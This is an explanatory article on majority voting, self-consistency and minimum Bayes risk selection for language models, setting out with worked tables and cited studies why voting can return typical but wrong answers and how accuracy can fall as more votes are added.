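# When majority voting and minimum Bayes risk selection return typical, bland or commonly shared wrong answers

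## How consensus selection works

Consensus selection methods give a language model the same prompt many times and return the output that agrees with the others or most resembles them. The two main methods are majority voting, which suits questions with short answers, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, which also works for longer texts such as translations and summaries. Neither needs an answer key or an outside checker, so both are easy to set up, and the choice depends on what the model tends to produce.

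### Sampling and the answer distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same text on every run. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and one near zero makes sampling nearly the same as greedy decoding.

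At temperatures above zero, the outputs soon diverge. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each step. The chance of drawing the top token ten times in a row is then 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 3,000.

When a question has a short answer, most of the variety among sampled texts doesn't matter, because many different texts give the same answer. Suppose 45% of all possible samples end in the answer 25, 30% end in 40, and the rest end in other numbers. These percentages are the answer distribution for that prompt at those sampling settings, and its mode, the most probable answer, is 25. A majority vote returns the most frequent answer among the samples drawn. (Strictly, this is a plurality vote, since the winner can have less than half the votes.) A small sample can miss the mode by chance,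 but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that the vote settles on the mode as the number of samples grows.

### Self-consistency

The best-known form of majority voting comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate reasoning before it answers. The procedure goes like this:

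1. Prompt the model to reason before answering. The original experiments did this with a few worked examples, eight of them for arithmetic.
2. Sample several outputs independently. The main experiments used 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and set the reasoning aside. For arithmetic, the parser looked for the number after the words "The answer is".
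4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

With m samples and final answers a₁ to aₘ, the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

In one of the paper's examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

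Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same rationale and describes the wrong paths as diverse and the errors as random.

The result of a majority vote depends on how the model's errors are distributed, as well as on how often it is right. Take a question that a model answers correctly in 30% of its samples. If the other 70% is spread evenly over twenty wrong answers, each gets 3.5%, and a vote over enough samples will almost always be right. If 40% instead goes to a single wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though the model's accuracy per sample is the same.

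In the original experiments, majority voting improved accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples, averaged over ten runs. The much smaller UL2-20B model went from 4.1% to 7.3%. These results date from 2022 and come from models that still got a lot of school arithmetic wrong, so they are a poor guide to how much voting helps today.

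More recent gains are smaller. In Loo's *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with fifteen, which used roughly fifteen times as many tokens. That difference is at most eight problems. Loo also had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the result is only loosely comparable with the 2022 one.

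Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used a strict count and tested the assumption that wrong answers scatter. The tests used Qwen3, an open-weight model family that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, this probability was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with reasoning on. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Wrong answers therefore scatter less with reasoning on, which weakens the original argument.

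The effect on accuracy is harder to see. Voting over eight samples instead of using one raised MATH-500 accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models in the study and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models had far fewer errors to fix. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. Althoubi therefore does not claim that the concentration of errors makes voting measurably worse overall. Concentrated errors are harder for voting to fix, but reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which a model is mostly wrong, and the two effects roughly cancel.

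### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Counting works when answers can match exactly. Two good translations of a long sentence will hardly ever be identical, so a rule for longer text needs some measure of partial agreement. MBR selection supplies one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r \in R} U(y, r)$$

Here C is the set of candidates, R is a set of N samples from the model, and U is the utility, which scores how well candidate y matches sample r. The utility could be exact match, word overlap, or a learned measure of similarity in meaning. The method averages each candidate's scores over all the samples and selects the candidate with the highest average. Often C and R are the same set, so each output is both a candidate and a sample used to score the others.

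The name "minimum Bayes risk" (MBR) comes from statistical decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss. If loss is utility with the sign reversed, maximising average utility is the same as minimising average loss. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) explains that candidates would ideally be compared with texts drawn from the distribution of what humans would write. Nobody has that distribution, so MBR uses samples from the model instead. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that existing MBR methods for raw language can only pick from the responses already generated, and cannot combine several into a better one.

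Majority voting is a special case of minimum Bayes risk selection, with exact match as the utility. Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and five samples give 1931, 1931, 1946, 1948 and 1949. The table shows how each candidate scores against all five samples, including itself. One column uses exact match (1 for the same year, 0 otherwise). The other uses closeness, so the candidate with the smallest average gap is best.

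| Candidate | Average exact match | Average gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (sampled twice) | 2/5 | 10.0 |
| 1946 | 1/5 | 7.0 |
| 1948 | 1/5 | 7.4 |
| 1949 | 1/5 | 8.0 |

Under exact match, a candidate's average utility is its share of the votes, so 1931 wins, as it would in a majority vote. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) describes self-consistency more generally as MBR selection in which the utility is 1 when two outputs have the same final answer, whatever their reasoning. If the utility measures closeness instead, the winner is 1946, a year that only one sample gave. Both columns use the same samples, so the consensus of a set of outputs is defined only relative to a chosen utility.

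### Three targets that are easy to confuse

People often say that a language model returns its "most likely answer", which could mean any of three things.

One possible target is the most probable whole text, the token sequence with the highest probability. Greedy decoding only approximates it, because taking the best token at each step can lead to a partial text with only improbable continuations. Beam search usually gets closer by keeping several promising partial texts at each step. Bertsch and colleagues note that MBR selection has the same target when it compares entire texts by exact match.

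Self-consistency is instead meant to select the most probable final answer, where an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning chains that lead to it. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 4% and ends in 40, and other chains bring the total for 40 to 20%. Thirty different chains, each with a probability of 1.5%, end in 25, for a total of 45%. The most probable answer is therefore 25, even though the most probable chain ends in 40.

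Wang and colleagues found that voting over samples could work better than searching for the most probable text. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples, but only 16.1% with beam search, which searched harder for a probable text by keeping ten partial texts. When they weighted each PaLM-540B vote on GSM8K by the full probability of its text, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%, not far above greedy decoding. A likely explanation is that this counts probability twice. Probable reasoning chains already turn up more often among the samples, so weighting them by probability again lets a few dominate and pulls the result back towards the most probable text.

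MBR selection with a graded utility picks the text nearest on average to all the others. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, describe this text as the medoid of the samples, the most central member under a given measure of similarity. They also prove that MBR picks the output closest to the sample distribution, where distance is how far the probability must move, on average, to end up entirely on that output.

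To check this on real text, they drew 128 responses per instruction from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and compared its MBR score with its distance from the centre of those vectors. Using ten principal components, they found a correlation of −0.85, so responses nearer the centre tended to score higher. A response's log probability was only weakly related to its position, so in this experiment a central response was not necessarily a probable one.

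### Why translators stopped trusting the most probable text

Researchers used MBR selection in speech recognition and parsing in the 1990s and in statistical machine translation in the early 2000s. They returned to it for neural machine translation largely because the most probable output was often a bad translation.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search procedure and ran it on an English–German test set. For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary systems worked because beam search failed to find the most probable output. Short outputs have an advantage because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, and because the probability of a long translation is split among a huge number of acceptable wordings.

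Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that critics had been too quick to blame the models, and that the fault lay at least partly with MAP decoding, the rule of seeking the most probable text. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each input sentence. On the test sets, all 1,000 samples were different for 41.5% to 87.3% of the sentences, depending on the translation direction. When the empty translation appeared, it did so about once in 1,000 samples.

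*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation algorithms, uses the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although nearly every real sequence will be a fairly even mixture of heads and tails. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts only part of the diagnosis. It agrees that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that seek probable texts might still be useful.

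When all the samples differ, majority voting can't choose among them because each has one vote. Minimum Bayes risk selection still can if its utility function gives partial credit for similarity. For example, among 1,000 sampled translations, an empty one shares no words with the other 999 and gets a very low average score, while a sensible one shares phrases with many of them and scores higher.

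Eikema and Aziz tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection with 30 samples, using METEOR, a score for the overlap between two translations, as the utility. Averaged over six language directions on the test sets, MBR selection scored 28.8, beam search 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4. MBR did better than beam search for Sinhala and Nepali and worse for German. The comparison slightly favors MBR because the final scores also used METEOR. Choosing the best of the same 30 samples by comparing them with a human reference translation scored 32.0, so the samples included better translations than the ones MBR selected.

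### Typicality without truth

The same gap exists for factual questions, because neither calculation uses the true answer. If the bridge in the earlier example really opened in 1949, the table stays the same and the correct answer loses under both utilities. Voting helps when correct answers are common among the samples, as they were on many of the problems in the 2022 experiments, but nothing in the rule tests whether this is true of a given question.

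More samples do not supply the missing information. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats the share of votes for an answer as an estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct, and splits the expected squared error into two parts. If the model gives the answer with probability p, and n is the number of samples, the error is

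$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \left(p - \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]\right)^2$$

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when ideally it would never give it. With 40 samples, the expected squared error in that answer's vote share is 0.366. Sampling variance accounts for 0.006 of this and shrinks as the number of samples grows. The remaining 0.36 is squared bias, which more samples don't reduce.

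Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar limit for MBR selection. Under certain assumptions about the utility, they bound the gap between the selected output and the best output by human standards. The main sampling term in the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Another term depends on the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and taking more samples does not reduce it.

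Even if a model's answers matched the human distribution perfectly, consensus selection could still return popular mistakes, because people repeat them too. In longer text, choosing the most typical output can favour generic wording over an unusual but accurate detail.

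## Working out which answer a vote will return

The result of a majority vote depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Anyone who knows those frequencies for a question can predict which answer will win, and roughly how many samples that will take, without knowing which answer is correct.

### Why the vote settles on the mode

In the earlier maths example, 45% of the model's samples end in 25, 30% end in 40, and the rest are spread over other numbers. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes gets closer to its probability as the samples accumulate. The top two answers are 15 percentage points apart, so 25 must lead once every share is less than 7.5 points from its probability. With 40 samples, a normal approximation gives the answer 25 about an 87% chance of winning.

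The same reasoning applies to any question with a single most probable answer. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on that question tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. If two or more answers tie exactly for most probable, chance decides the winner among them, however many samples are drawn.

*When More Sampling Hurts* points out that if a model sometimes gets a question right but usually gets it wrong in the same way, drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct towards 1 but lowers the chance that the vote returns a correct answer towards 0.

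A benchmark's accuracy is the average over its questions. If accuracy on each question heads for 1 or 0, the average heads for the share of questions whose mode is correct, or the mode-correct rate:

$$\lim_{K\to\infty} \text{accuracy with } K \text{ votes} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(\text{the mode of question } i \text{ is correct})$$

Here m is the number of questions. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Inference Scaling Laws* and show that the expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast. Convergence can still be slow, because the rate depends on the model and the questions, and a near-tie between two answers takes many samples to resolve.

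The limit can be high or very low. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) used majority voting as a baseline for another method. On MATH-500, voting over 50 samples from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 77.7%, against 63.3% for greedy decoding. On a chemical reaction classification task, voting with the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored at most 6.9% at any temperature tested, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 31.9%.

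### Condorcet's theorem and the version for many answers

The oldest result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose independently between two options, each with the same probability p of being right. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right tends to 1 if p is above one half, tends to 0 if p is below one half, and remains one half if p is exactly one half. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves the result for p above one half using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. *Odds Law* (2026) shows how quickly the majority becomes reliable in that case, with n voters reaching the wrong verdict with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

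With repeated sampling, the voters are samples from one model. The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes, as in the earlier example of a question answered correctly in 30% of samples.

The table compares two questions that a model answers correctly in 40% of its samples. On one, the errors split evenly between two wrong answers, while on the other they are all the same wrong answer. The vote breaks ties by choosing at random among the most common answers.

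| Votes | Correct 0.4, two wrong answers at 0.3 each | Correct 0.4, one wrong answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.489 | 0.267 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

With three votes, the majority is correct if all three are correct (0.4³ = 0.064) or exactly two are (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288), so the entry in the last column is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

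Questions like the one in the middle column are common in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyses 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was its most common one on 45%. So on more than half of the problems where a large vote succeeds, a single sample is usually wrong.

*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast with two quantities. A question's "bewilderment" is the share of samples that are spread across minor wrong answers. Its "deceptiveness" is the share of the remaining samples that give the leading wrong answer. As votes are added, accuracy tends to 1 if deceptiveness is below 0.5 and to 0 if it is above 0.5. Bewilderment affects only how fast this happens, provided that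 no minor wrong answer becomes as common as the leading one.

Another test used a practical task, in which Llama3-8B extracted three facts about patients' hearts from 500 clinical reports. Voting raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.89 for one fact and from 0.70 to 0.74 for another, and left it at 0.94 for the third. Small gains are expected when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because voting then changes few answers.

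A record of which samples were right or wrong therefore isn't enough to predict the result of a vote, since both questions in the table would show 40% correct. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) make this point in *Which Answers Agree?* and work out the range of voting accuracies that such incomplete records allow. If the records also include how often each answer appeared, their Plurality-U algorithm calculates the exact average voting accuracy over every possible subset of a given size. Someone with 64 stored answers per question could use it to find the average accuracy of a nine-sample vote without drawing subsets at random. Anyone who plans to vote should therefore store the answers as well as whether each one was right.

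### When extra votes lower accuracy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a key property of self-consistency that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. The last column of the table above is a counterexample for a single question. The claim can also be false for accuracy averaged over many questions, which can rise at first and then fall.

Suppose a benchmark has only two-option questions. The model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.4.

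| Votes | Questions at 0.9 | Questions at 0.4 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.267 | 0.633 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

A single sample is right 65% of the time on average. A majority vote over three samples is slightly more accurate, but a vote over nine is less accurate than a single sample, and a very large vote is right only about 50% of the time. Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, and on half of these questions the model is right less than 50% of the time. Applying the theorem to the 65% average would wrongly predict that voting approaches 100% accuracy.

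Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact analysis of the two-option case that explains the turn. Let q be the probability of a correct sample on one question, and let P with a subscript be the accuracy for that number of votes. Two extra votes change the accuracy by

$$P_{2n+3}(q) - P_{2n+1}(q) = \binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

The formula comes from counting close results, because two more votes can change the winner only if the existing votes split n + 1 to n. If the correct answer is one vote behind, two more correct votes put it ahead, and if it is one vote ahead, two wrong votes put it behind. The last factor, 2q − 1, is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. For a given question, adding votes therefore either always raises the chance that the correct answer wins or always lowers it.

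The factor q(1 − q) determines how long accuracy keeps changing as votes are added. It is 0.09 for the questions at 0.9 and 0.24 for those at 0.4, and its exponent rises by one with each extra pair of votes, so the gains on the easy questions shrink much faster than the losses on the hard ones. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.072 on the easy questions and lowers it by 0.048 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises it by only 0.019 on the easy questions and lowers it by 0.035 on the hard ones. In general, questions near an even split account for a growing share of the change as the vote gets larger.

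Other mixtures produce accuracy curves with different shapes. Liu plots five benchmarks that all start at 75% accuracy with one vote. As votes are added, one stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips before climbing past its starting point. A model that always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, for example, would produce a flat line. Liu also constructs a benchmark whose accuracy changes direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls can never total more than 50 percentage points.

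Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had already found a rise and fall in voting accuracy on real data. They ran GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions from MMLU, accuracy rose with the first few calls and then fell. The same happened on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts, as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000.

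To find out why, they separated the questions that a very large vote would get right from those it would get wrong. As the number of votes grew, accuracy rose steadily in the first group and fell steadily in the second. On one claim from the second group, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost always return the wrong one.

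GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one would have a different mix of questions and a different turning point. But the same mechanism applies to any model, provided that its most likely answer is wrong on some questions and enough of those questions are close to an even split.

Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of votes in a two-part mixture like the one in the table. For that mixture it gives 2.8, or about three votes, which matches the table. As printed, the conditions in their theorem about which mixtures rise and which fall imply that this mixture improves steadily, but the arithmetic shows that it does not. The proof's formula for the effect of two extra votes is equivalent to Liu's and gives the correct shape.

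### How many samples it takes

The number of samples needed to find the mode depends mainly on the gap between the two most probable answers. Dufour and colleagues prove a simple bound. With K samples, A possible answers and a gap of g,

$$P(\text{the vote misses the mode}) \le (A-1)\,e^{-Kg^2/2}$$

The proof compares the mode with one rival at a time. Each sample adds one to the mode's lead over that rival if it matches the mode, subtracts one if it matches the rival, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. On average, the lead grows by at least g per sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its mean, then shows that the lead is zero or negative with probability at most exp(−Kg²/2). Adding up these probabilities for the A − 1 rivals gives the bound.

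For the question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the gap is 0.1, and the bound guarantees that the vote returns the mode with 95% probability after about 740 samples. Doubling the gap to 0.2 cuts this to about 185, and halving it to 0.05 raises it to nearly 3,000. The number of possible answers matters much less. With 1,000 answers instead of three and the same gap of 0.1, the bound gives the same guarantee after about 2,000 samples.

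These figures are conservative. For the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 question, a normal approximation gives about 250 samples instead of 740. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, gives a rougher rule of about 4/g² samples for a gap of g, or 400 for a gap of 0.1. By this rule, 40 samples can reliably separate the top two answers only if they are at least about 32 percentage points apart.

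A better proof would not remove the dependence on the square of the gap, g. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, show that in some cases a vote with 1/g² samples or fewer still fails a fixed fraction of the time. They contrast this with best-of-n selection, which picks the sample that a separate reward model scores highest. Best-of-n needs a number of samples proportional to only 1/g, because the correct answer has to appear just once, but this assumes a reward model that always ranks the correct answer first.

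*When More Sampling Hurts* suggests that voting stops helping once the number of samples roughly reaches the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 question that number is 2.9, but the vote is still far from settled after three samples. The gap is therefore a safer guide for a single question. Benchmark averages tend to level off sooner than the closest questions do. In the Llama data, average accuracy changed little after about 64 samples.

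A vote over a few samples can miss the model's most likely answer as easily when that answer is wrong as when it is correct. If a wrong answer is only slightly more likely than the correct one, a small vote will sometimes return the correct answer by luck, and a larger vote will do so less often.

Extrapolating from a small trial is risky for the same reason. Liu shows that, for two-option questions, J marked samples per question are enough to estimate the accuracy of any vote of up to J samples. For larger votes, two benchmarks can produce identical trial results and still have different accuracies. Adding more questions to the trial doesn't fix this, because the estimate needs more samples on each question.

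### What the results assume

All of these results assume the samples are independent draws from a fixed answer distribution. Condorcet's theorem also assumes two options and the same accuracy for every voter. Liu's analysis also assumes two options but allows accuracy to vary from question to question. The benchmark limit and the margin bound allow any finite number of answers, as long as each question has a single most probable answer.

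Separate calls to one model with the same prompt and settings should be nearly independent, because no call has access to another's output. The Llama data can be used to check this because they include five separate runs on the same problems. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between runs barely more than chance would produce, and the estimated correlation from that extra variation was about 0.0007.

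Independent samples can still repeat the same mistake if the model gives one wrong answer a high probability. Several answers requested in a single conversation are not independent, since the model can copy or avoid what it wrote earlier. Different models can also share errors, so a vote among them can still return a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues' analysis allows the prompt to vary, with each call using a randomly chosen wording or set of examples. The vote then settles on the mode of the answer distribution averaged over those prompts, which may not be the mode for any one of them.

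*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) compares voting at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 and concludes that sample diversity affects both the accuracy that voting converges to and how quickly it converges. A prediction of which answer a vote will return may therefore be wrong if the samples are drawn at a different temperature from the one it was based on.

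Dufour and colleagues give a small artificial example in which the most common output changes although the model's raw scores do not. The model chooses between the tokens A and B twice, and the correct output is AB. If the software draws fresh random noise for each choice, as ordinary sampling does, AB is the most common output at 36%. If it draws the noise once and reuses it for both choices, AB falls to 20%, while AA and BB rise to 40% each. A large vote therefore returns the correct answer when the noise is fresh and a wrong one when it is reused.

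## How often a correct answer is outvoted

A correct answer can appear many times among a model's samples and still lose the vote. Researchers measure how often correct answers lose by comparing coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct, with voting accuracy, the share for which the vote returns the correct answer. A vote can only return an answer that some sample gave, so coverage minus voting accuracy is the share of questions on which a correct answer was sampled but lost.

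### Maths problems

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick calculated both numbers from logs that other researchers had released. One set has 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on GSM8K, and the other has the MATH-500 samples discussed earlier, from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

| Problems | Model | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 87% | 100% |
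| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | about 27% | 45% | 88% |

Llama-3-8B solved essentially every GSM8K problem at least once, but majority voting returned a wrong answer on 13% of them. On MATH-500, the correct answer appeared but was outvoted on 43% of the problems, and it won on only slightly more.

More than half of the vote's successes on MATH-500 depended on the model's errors being scattered across different wrong answers. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On another 68%, it was right at least once but no more than half the time, and the vote returned the correct answer on a little over a third of those (25 of the 68 percentage points). On the rest, the errors weren't scattered enough for the correct answer to win.

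Coverage is a generous measure, because a sample with faulty reasoning can reach the right answer by luck. It means very little on multiple-choice tests, where someone guessing at random among four options 64 times has only about a one in 100 million chance of never picking the correct one. High coverage also doesn't mean that any method can identify the correct answer. As *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out, extra reasoning or verification can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

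### Graduate-level science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions that backfire, meaning that a vote over 64 samples is less accurate, on average, than a single sample. The test set was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

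Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions, fixed the thresholds publicly, and then tested them on the other 151. The main prediction was that at least a third of the questions would backfire. On the 151 test questions, 60.3% did for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. (Bahuguna later found that three questions from the original exploratory list were also in the test set, which is too few to matter much.)

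Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% and 65.7%. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen is 49.5% to 63.6%, so voting probably, though not certainly, hurts on most questions of this kind for that model.

Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both results can hold because voting tends to reduce accuracy only a little on the questions it hurts and raises it a lot on some of the questions it helps. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the model is right 15% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. On the other four it is right 65% of the time. A single sample scores 35% on average. A very large vote gets the first six wrong every time and the other four right every time, so it scores 40%, five points higher, even though it lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions.

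The real data look similar. The largest loss on any question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

When the vote is very large, the backfire rate equals the gap between coverage and voting accuracy. Both are the share of questions that the model occasionally gets right but for which its most common answer is wrong. In Bahuguna's second run of 64 samples per question, Qwen was wrong every time on only 10 of the 198 questions, so its coverage was about 95%. Subtracting the voting accuracy of 36.9% leaves 58%, close to the measured backfire rate of 56.6%.

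This makes the headline result less surprising. On a four-option test, even a guessing model will occasionally answer almost any question correctly, so almost every question that the vote gets wrong counts as a backfire. A vote that is right on only 37% of the questions will therefore backfire on most of the rest. By the same subtraction, a large vote would backfire on about 43% of the MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-1B and 13% of the GSM8K problems for Llama-3-8B.

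Voting on GPQA Diamond still gave slightly more correct answers in total than taking one sample, but it used 64 times as many samples. That gain is fragile, since Qwen's overall improvement came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. On the 151 test questions alone, Qwen scored 31.8% with either one sample or 64. Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so its results are weaker evidence of how voting affects a model with some knowledge of the subject.

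Backfire was most common in chemistry (66.7% for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama) and least common in biology (36.8% and 42.1%). However, there were only 19 biology questions, and Bahuguna does not try to explain the difference.

### Trying to choose which questions to vote on

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, one fix is to vote only where it helps. Bahuguna estimated the potential gain by using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64. The maximum gain over a single sample, adjusted for choosing and scoring on the same samples, was roughly 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Ordinary voting gained three or four points, and it is difficult to get any of the rest without the answer key.

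The first attempt drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it. Otherwise it went on to vote over 64 samples. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, against 36.9% and 31.3% for always using 64 votes. It needed fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but did not improve accuracy. None of the 22 combinations of settings that Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better.

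The method's design may be part of the reason. Both branches return a majority answer, and when six or more of the first eight samples agree, the full vote will nearly always choose the same answer. Stopping the vote early therefore does little to prevent a wrong answer from winning.

Agreement among samples was also a poor guide to whether the vote was correct. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the vote was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% for questions on which less than half of its samples agreed. Llama's high-agreement group had only 35 questions, so this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that high agreement helped.

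The second attempt used token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The method accepted the most common of four answers if their average entropy was low, and otherwise voted over 64. It matched the accuracy of a single sample for Qwen and of the full vote for Llama. The average entropy measured how predictable the prose was, because the answer letter was only one of about 602 tokens in an average chain of reasoning. In the samples that Bahuguna checked, the average entropy was 0.2232 over the whole chain and 0.2237 without the answer.

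Bahuguna then used new samples from Qwen to test whether the answer-token margin could show when the model was unsure. This margin compares the probability of the answer letter the model wrote with that of the next most likely option. Samples that disagreed with the majority did not have smaller margins. On 69 questions held back for this test, the model still favoured the letter it wrote in a typical dissenting sample by odds of at least 780 million to one. Its reasoning had apparently settled the answer before it wrote the letter.

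A large margin is weak evidence that the model can handle a question, but it is no detectable help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Over the whole benchmark, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had odds above about 22,000 to one. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from about −5 to +2. Bahuguna did not build a routing method that uses the margin, and a more complicated rule based on it might still help.

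In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna attributed all the failures to confidence not tracking correctness, but withdrew that explanation in the second. Bahuguna now says that the entropy method measured the wrong thing, that the margin fails because nearly every answer has an extreme margin, and that the failure of agreement has no known explanation.

Althoubi proposes that agreement fails because reasoning concentrates a model's errors on the same wrong answer. Reasoning can't be the only cause, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. In Althoubi's data, errors on GPQA Diamond are heavily concentrated even with reasoning off, which would be enough to produce confident wrong majorities.

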